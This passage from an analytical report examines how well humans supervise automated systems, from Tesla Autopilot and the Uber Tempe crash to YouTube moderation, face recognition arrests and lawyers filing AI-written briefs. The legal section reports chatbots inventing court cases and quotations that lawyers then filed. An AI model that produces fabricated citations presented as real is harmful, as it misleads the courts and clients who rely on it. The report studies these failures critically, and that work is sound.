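### Emergency braking reverses the roles

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road while a person drives, and it warns the driver or brakes if a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted. Nissan Rogues with this feature had about half as many rear-end crashes on motorways as Rogues without it, and studies across many makes of car found similar reductions.

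Automatic braking is far better proven than partial automation, although both may use the same sensors. This is probably because of how the work is divided. The driver still steers and controls speed, and so has to keep watching the road, while the software watches for rare events, a job that Mackworth's watchers did badly. The software has weaknesses, especially at high speed and with trucks or motorcycles ahead, but when it misses a hazard, the driver is no worse off than without it, unless they have come to depend on it.

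This suggests keeping a remotely driven car's own collision avoidance switched on. If the driver makes a mistake, the car has a backup that doesn't depend on the data link.

### The Autopilot investigation

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated and closed the case without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had begun disabling Autopilot for the rest of a drive when drivers ignored its warnings.

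In August 2021 the agency opened a new investigation, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It widened this in June 2022 into the engineering analysis known as EA22-002. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because they had too little information, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

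| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver cancelled the automatic steering, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, are the most informative about supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten, and for less than two seconds in eight. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

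These drivers had passed Tesla's test of attention but were not monitoring the road. In one case, in March 2023, a Tesla traveling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Crash reports, like aviation accident reports, leave out the people who acted in time, so the 82% doesn't measure how often Autopilot drivers fail. Autopilot would almost certainly have crashed far more often without a driver, since Tesla designed it to leave many hazards to the driver. The investigation provides good evidence for a narrower finding, that drivers who crashed often had time to act and didn't.

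The crash counts don't establish that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA found that Tesla's remote data came largely from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Other carmakers relied mostly on customers' reports, so comparing the companies' counts would have been unfair to Tesla.

The agency criticized the design instead. When a driver turned the wheel slightly to correct the car's course, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, so a supervisor could add an error without knowing they had intervened. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part, and it helps to explain the crashes in which the steering was off but the cruise control was still on. In the earlier, more detailed part of the analysis, 43 of 55 such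 crashes came less than five seconds after the driver's input.

NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver. Other carmakers' systems also had weak checks. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that most systems had some safeguards against inattention, but that they were not robust enough.

### The recall and its review

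In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car with Autopilot it had sold in the United States. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Tesla said that the driver is responsible for the car's movement at all times, but accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. It enlarged the warnings on some models, checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the motorway, and suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. With an optional setting, accidentally overriding the steering also switched off cruise control, so that the car would slow noticeably.

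NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a review of the remedy on the same day. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the update. When the agency ran tests with the cabin camera covered, the warnings began no sooner than before. The new setting for accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

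The criticism of the design is persuasive, but the 20 crashes are poor evidence that the recall failed. They occurred over about four and a half months, whereas NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in roughly the year to August 2023, a much faster pace. The lower number might reflect better supervision, or only that some cars got the update late and some reports had not yet arrived. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles that drivers covered on Autopilot before and after the update, which are needed to tell these explanations apart. Almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention.

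Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also drives on city streets under the owner's supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars that had it, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes, Xinhua (2025) reported. In six crashes the car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Even an attentive supervisor has much less time to brake at a red light than a driver would, because the supervisor must first wait to see whether the car will brake by itself.

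### The Tempe crash

Professional safety drivers ought to supervise better than owners, because supervising is their whole job. The best-documented failure occurred on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't regulate, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

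| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; it holds back braking for one second |
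| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also predicted no movement for unknown objects.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver when it began. If a collision had become unavoidable by the end of that second, the software would not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving,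 which left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency.

The driver was streaming a television show on a phone near the bottom of the centre console, and looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. A car braking from 45 mph at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

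The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for making such distraction likely and dangerous. The company had disabled the Volvo's safety systems without fully replacing them. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and that its testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also criticized Arizona for overseeing such tests too loosely.

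The board's view that a second person would have reduced the risk seems to conflict with Skitka's finding that pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals. But the situations differ, because removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, and a colleague in the next seat may well discourage someone from watching television. The board inferred the benefit from one crash and did not test it.

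After the crash, Uber restored the Volvo's systems, returned to two operators per car and began monitoring their attention. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is right, the software changes alone would have prevented the crash, whatever the driver was doing. A remote supervisor would depend even more on such changes, because when an alert comes 0.2 seconds before impact, the crash could happen before the picture reaches the screen.

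### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

Developers can fairly reply that Tempe was one crash, and that safety drivers have prevented many others that never made the news. The best evidence for this comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Schwall and colleagues at the company, covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained person behind the wheel. Whenever that person took over, Waymo could simulate what would have happened if they had not.

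The cars were in 18 collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the safety drivers had not taken over. By this estimate, the drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate counts the drivers' successes as well as their failures, which the Autopilot investigation could not do.

The estimate depends on Waymo's simulations, which require assumptions about how other road users would have behaved. A pedestrian might have jumped back, or a following driver might have been slower to brake. Waymo also had an interest in the results, although finding more prevented crashes would have made its software look worse. None of the 47 contacts, real or simulated, was likely to cause severe injury, so the estimate provides little evidence about deaths.

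Still, the evidence indicates that safety drivers are useful. Waymo's were trained, and the software they supervised made enough mistakes for them to correct. More reliable software would leave them less to correct, so the Waymo result strongly supports using safety drivers during testing but gives weaker support for keeping them in a mature service.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

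Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, seems to offer a direct test of human supervision on board. It opened in June 2025 with an employee, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, in the front seat of each car. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter by Brad Munchen that is critical of the company, counted 19 crashes with monitors on board and 24 without in federal reports up to September 2026. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles.

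This is one commentator's unofficial tally, and it omits the most important number, the miles driven with monitors. The driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles. At that rate, 19 crashes would correspond to about 1.6 million miles. The cars with monitors crashed less often than the driverless ones only if they drove farther than that, so the raw counts don't show whether monitors helped, made no difference or did harm.

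Chance also makes the crash rate uncertain. Even if the service had not changed, 24 crashes in two million miles would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 8 to 18 per million miles. The driverless cars had three reported crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. Motorhead interprets the rise as worsening safety, because crashes grew faster than miles. Two months of higher counts are a reason to look more closely, but too few to establish a trend.

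Even if the mileage were known, it would be hard to compare the cars with and without monitors fairly. Tesla presumably kept changing its software, so the later cars differed from the earlier ones in more than the missing monitor. It also expanded to other cities, including Dallas. On 3 September 2026 it began using the Cybercab, a new vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A sensible company would also remove monitors first where it expected the least trouble, which would make the driverless cars look safer.

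Some of the crashes were as minor as a clipped mirror, but each group included one that put someone in hospital. For months the public could not tell the minor crashes from the serious ones, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its reports as confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the fuller reports that later appeared, including two crashes in which a remote employee was driving while a monitor sat in the car. Because a person was driving, those two crashes do not show how well monitors supervise software.

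Crash counts also exclude dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In September 2026 a member of the public sent NHTSA videos and alleged that the robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened the agency's evaluation, lists no crashes. A monitor who noticed speeding could have reported it or stopped the car, but neither would have changed the crash counts.

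Tesla could answer much of the question from its own records by publishing how often monitors intervened and simulating what each car would have done without them, as Waymo did in Phoenix.

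## Human staff behind shops, moderation and face recognition, 2015 to 2026

Passengers in Austin could see Tesla's safety monitors, but many of the people who support commercial AI services work out of customers' sight, often in another country. Customers may not know these people exist, and outsiders can rarely measure what they contribute.

### Just Walk Out

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, cameras and sensors record what customers take from the shelves. Customers leave without stopping at a till and later get a bill by email. In 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India were working on the system in mid-2022. Its follow-up, *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, says their jobs included labelling images and video to train the software and double-checking some transactions.

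*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that Amazon's cashier-free checkout system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon disputed the number of staff and called the reports "erroneous", according to The Verge Today. But it acknowledged that staff might check "a small minority" of visits where the software could not determine with complete confidence what someone had taken, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*.

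The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Amazon gave no number for its small minority, and it was replying almost two years after the period in question. The 700 reviews may also include labelling for training. Staff who check an uncertain purchase before the bill goes out are giving assistance on request. Labelling old footage isn't supervision, because it happens too late to change the bill.

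Neither account gives the share of bills that were wrong, with or without human review. A high review rate could mean that the software was poor at recognising purchases, or that Amazon had set it to send even slightly uncertain purchases to reviewers. When Amazon scaled the system back in 2024, an executive gave a different reason: people buying many groceries could not see their total until after they had left.

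### Presto's order takers

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, found this false. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text. A person at another site, often in the Philippines or India, then read the text and entered the order, and the software spoke a confirmation. This version needed a person for every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, needed a person for about 70% of orders.

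Presto had reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own employees, so an order typed by someone in the Philippines could count as automated. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's findings are about disclosure, and it did not find that the staff got orders wrong. Presto's internal messages suggest that the company relied on the staff to get orders right. In January 2022, months before Presto deployed its own technology, an executive wrote that accuracy was "not a major concern" with humans in the loop and predicted that it could reach 95% or more.

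Diners who got the right meal lost little by not knowing who had typed the order. Investors had more to lose, because order takers' wages reduce the savings that automation is supposed to bring. More honest statements would have protected investors, but they would not have made orders more accurate.

Presto later announced a version that works without off-site staff and hands difficult orders to the restaurant's employees, according to Verdict Foodservice. Comparing its mistakes with those of the staffed version at the same restaurants would measure what the off-site staff contributed. The contribution of remote staff is also hard to measure at robotaxi firms that don't publish how often those staff intervene. Presto's figures show that an intervention rate must include interventions by everyone who can make them.

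### YouTube without most of its moderators

YouTube's software flags videos that may break its rules, and reviewers normally decide whether to remove them. In March 2020 the company sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove many videos without a check. It chose the second option, knowing that the software would remove some videos that broke no rules.

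The table compares the first full quarter under this policy with the two quarters before it. The removal counts and the 2019 appeals come from YouTube's reports, as relayed by Tubefilter (2020). The 2020 appeals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
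|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube removed 87% more videos than in the previous quarter, but only 27% more than in the same quarter of 2019, when it removed almost nine million according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Appeals rose roughly in line with removals, but reviewers granted twice as large a share of them, so the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled.

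This is a natural experiment in the sense that the moderators left because of a virus, not because of the quality of their work. But YouTube also changed its software's threshold, accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The figures therefore show the combined effect of losing reviewers and changing the threshold. Keeping the old threshold without the reviewers would probably have led to fewer wrongful removals.

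YouTube said that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software, which is better evidence of what they contributed. If most of those decisions are right, they prevent far more wrongful removals than appeals reverse. YouTube did not say how many harmful videos the reviewers clear by mistake.

Facebook also sent reviewers home, but the result differed for some kinds of content. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explains that the company relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and self-injury, so it acted on fewer of these posts when it had fewer reviewers. Its removals of hate speech, where it had expanded automation, rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. The effect of losing reviewers depends on whether the software may act on a post without them.

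YouTube began bringing moderators back that September. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reported.

### What appeals can and cannot reveal

The 50% reinstatement rate covers only videos whose owners appealed, so it is not the error rate for all removals. If the appeal decisions were correct, YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos that quarter, or 1.4% of all removals, and was right to remove the roughly 164,000 videos whose appeals it rejected. Nobody appealed the other 11.1 million removals, so from the appeal data alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6%.

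The true rate was probably well below 50%, since people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. It was probably also above 1.4%, because many people with a good case don't appeal. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to MyJoyOnline (2020). YouTube also usually withheld strikes, which can lead to a channel's closure, when no person had reviewed the removal, so owners had less to contest.

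Changes in the reinstatement rate are more informative than its level. If similar people appealed in both quarters, the jump from 25% to 50% means the removals they contested had become much less accurate. But withholding strikes may have changed who appealed, perhaps leaving a larger share of people who were sure they had done nothing wrong. An appeal may also fall in a later quarter than the removal, because creators have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. And YouTube revised its reinstatement figures for late 2019 in June 2020, after the numbers in the table were published, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

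Appeals also can't reveal harmful videos that YouTube failed to remove. To measure those, the company has reviewers examine a random sample of viewed videos. YouTube reported in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that, by this measure, 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. The pandemic also disrupted the sampling. Data from part of late March and early April 2020 may not be representative because there were too few people to check every sample, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

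Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. The estimate covers Meta's whole enforcement system, so it doesn't measure what human reviewers add. In one of Meta's tests, new language models detected celebrity impersonation better than its existing software and reviewers did, and the company plans to use less human review for tasks that are easy to automate.

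A robotaxi operator could use random sampling, as YouTube does, to estimate how often its cars should have asked for help but didn't.

### Choosing a face from a list

YouTube's reviewers judge one video at a time, whereas staff who use face recognition often have to choose among strangers whom the software selected because they look alike. A passport office, for example, may search its database for an applicant's face to check whether that person already holds a passport under another name. The software returns the closest matches, and a member of staff decides whether any of them is the applicant.

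White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used real Australian passport photographs to test how well people check the candidates suggested by such software. Each participant saw a photograph of an applicant and eight candidates from a database of more than a million images. In half of the lists, one candidate was the applicant, photographed years earlier. Participants had 18 seconds to pick that person or answer that nobody matched.

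The 48 untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time. The 24 passport officers, who had limited training and checked such lists in their daily work, were right 48.1% of the time. Officers with more years in the job did no better. Seven specialist examiners, who had much more training and spent more of their day comparing faces, were right 69.1% of the time. They picked the wrong person far less often than the others, but were just as likely to say that nobody matched when the applicant was on the list.

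Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50% and caught no fraud, so overall accuracy is a crude measure of this work. Matches were also far more common in the test than in real passport checks. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent, and expect officers to miss a larger share when matches are that rare.

White and colleagues conclude that human error could halve the accuracy of face recognition systems. In an official test, the same software had put the right person among its top eight matches about 90% of the time. The officers had a different task, which was to decide whether the right person was in the list and, if so, which face was theirs. They also could not have searched a million passports without the software. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary staff are a weak safeguard against a wrong match, but it doesn't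 show that the system would do better without them.

The study also doesn't show why the examiners did better. Training, feedback and working with other specialists may have helped, or people with a talent for faces may have stayed in the job. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task, which makes sense under either explanation. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%.

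Staff may do worse still when the software suggests an answer. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people judged pairs of photographs that were sometimes labelled as a match or a mismatch. Participants found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge a pair correctly without help. Screen layout also matters. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) asked 180 untrained people to memorise a face and then look for it in lists of 50 faces, modelled on the Italian police's system. When the face was absent, people wrongly picked someone less often if the screen showed a larger group of candidates at once than if it showed one or four.

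### Wrongful arrests

The Italian system always returns 50 candidates, even if the suspect is not in the database, so an officer who expects to find the culprit among them can always find someone who looks similar.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Michigan State Police had run an image of the thief from the shop's video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The state police warned in their report that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

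In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a similar search. The victim had picked her from a photo line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

People confirmed the match in both cases, but this added little independent evidence. The software searches a large database for the person who looks most like the suspect. A witness who then sees that person among less similar strangers is likely to make the same mistake because of the resemblance. Checking an alibi, phone records or Woodruff's own appearance would have tested the match against information the software did not have. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

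These cases can't show how often such searches lead to wrongful arrests, because police departments rarely publish how many searches they run or how many false matches officers reject.

### A cancelled alert at a Baltimore County school

A reviewer's correct decision can also fail to prevent harm. On 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert reported a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A student, Taki Allen, had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gives the timeline.

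| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. The teenagers say that officers drew guns, made them kneel and handcuffed them.

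The three reviewers took about two minutes to decide, correctly, to cancel the alert. Police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, so slow checking was not the problem. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the state's inspector general for education found that people could overlook the cancellation if they enlarged the images or watched the video on a phone. The school's procedures also allowed staff to pass a cancelled alert to the police as a possible active threat.

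In a safer design, a cancellation would replace the alert on every screen, and the precinct would check an alert's status before sending officers. A remote assistant for a driverless car faces the same problem when a police officer or fire crew at the scene acts on older information.

Omnilert's own monitoring staff had also looked at the images and passed them on. The inspector general found that this monitoring normally filters out 96% of the objects the software flags, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required such a call. The system therefore needed human review to be usable, even though that review failed that evening. The figures don't include guns that the software never flagged. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in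 January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software missed the gunman's handgun, which would mean its reviewers had no alert to check.

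## Professionals checking generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Omnilert's reviewers only had to decide whether each image showed a gun. Generative AI produces text, images or code on request, and a lawyer checking an AI-written brief has to look for many kinds of error anywhere in the document. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that such output often has no settled standard of correctness. A report can mislead the reader through its choice of facts even when every fact is right.

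Other errors, such as a citation of a court case that doesn't exist, are easy to check for. Since 2023, professionals have missed both kinds. Some skipped an easy check, while others made a real effort and still didn't find the problem.

### What the pooled experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on non-generative AI. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which puts different kinds of scores on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

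In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published the update on generative AI, which covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is one measured comparison, and a single experiment can produce several.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
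| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Both analyses found that, on average, people working with AI outperformed people alone (augmentation) but did not outperform the better of the person or the AI alone (synergy). The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that combinations have become worse, because the margins of error overlap and leaving out unusual experiments moves the newer figure to −0.20. The synergy comparison is also demanding, because researchers identify the better of the two from the same experiment's scores, so a lucky result for either can raise the score the combination has to beat.

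Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In the update, people gained more from working with AI when it was better than they were.

As AI improves, it will outperform the people who work with it on more tasks. A remote assistant, however, should be compared with the software only on the cases that reach the assistant, and the software may still be weaker on those.

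This is one reason to divide the work instead of having both partners make the same decision. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. In the update, division of labour was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues examined many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. These figures don't prove that dividing the work helps, though the idea is promising and fits the Swedish breast-screening trial.

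Results also varied greatly between experiments. About 94% of the variation in the update's synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 can't predict the result in a particular law firm or control room. The estimate of 0.53 may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits.

The update is an example of people checking generative AI. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A model from another company then re-examined 30 more at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers does not rule out errors in nearly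 one paper in ten, and two models may make the same mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits.

### Performance, safety and the chance to learn

A defender of human oversight can reply that these experiments measured performance rather than safety. A supervisor could lower the average score and still prevent the worst outcomes. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so few of the experiments resemble the job of a trained employee who watches a system and has the authority to stop it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangements researchers study may differ from those used in practice.

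The reply is right about the limits of the evidence, but it doesn't show that trained staff do better. The trials of doctors using language models don't support that claim, and the reply's best evidence comes from Waymo's safety drivers, who could take control of the car.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues raise a different objection, that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 tasks, no practice, and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

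Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Synergy averaged −0.31 with explanations but no feedback and 0.30 with both, although the second estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and the true value could be zero or below. A plausible reason is that an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

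Many professionals work without prompt feedback. A lawyer whose brief contains an unnoticed error, for example, may never hear about it.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file an AI-written brief are supervising by approval. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, points out that they must check every fact and citation before filing. Courts can punish lawyers who don't.

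In the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the man's lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which confirmed nothing because ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had failed as gatekeepers, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings.

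Even a specific warning may not stop a lawyer from filing false citations. In *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal, the opposing lawyer discovered that six cases in the opening brief did not exist. The lawyer responsible blamed citation or formatting errors and then filed more invented cases, for a total of 23 false citations. At the hearing, the lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, although a lawyer's check is supposed to remove errors like those in the other 10%. NYSBA reports that this defense did not impress the judges, who imposed a $5,000 penalty for the false citations.

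Training doesn't guarantee that professionals will check AI output. In December 2025 a federal court in Mississippi disqualified lawyers who had cited invented and misrepresented cases produced with the chatbot Grok, and ordered an audit of their past filings. Charlotin notes that the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI in five other cases, although the lawyers had attended training.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The count was 712 in December 2025, when Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin was finding five or six a day. Most cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal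 Work Against Real Court Records*, so they are not failures of professional review. In October 2026, Vaquill, a legal technology company, counted 1,492 United States cases in Charlotin's database, of which 587, or 39%, involved lawyers.

Charlotin's database records decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, AI-assisted filings that were correct, and cases where review worked because lawyers caught the errors before filing. The count therefore can't be used to calculate an error rate.

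*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the known American incidents by the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023 to get a rate of one in 41,000. But many of those cases may have involved no AI, and Clio acknowledges that some false citations go unnoticed. The rate does not measure how often AI invents a case or how often lawyers fail to catch it.

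Some evidence suggests that lawyers catch many of AI's errors. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that specialized legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. If even a small share of such errors reached the courts and someone noticed them, the database would probably contain far more than 587 American lawyer cases. Either lawyers remove most of the errors or most of the remaining ones go unnoticed, and the database can't show which. A firm could find out by keeping its AI drafts and counting the false citations before and after review.

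The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. If that is right, the fall is not evidence that people have become better at checking the software's work.

The errors may also be getting harder to spot. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law, which a lawyer will miss by confirming only that the case exists.

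Repeating the duty to check may achieve little. Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library. Lawyers already had to do this, and on-screen instructions to verify did not make Skitka's students more careful. Using software to compare every citation with court records would be more reliable. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, already offers free tools for such checks. People could then concentrate on whether a real case supports the argument.

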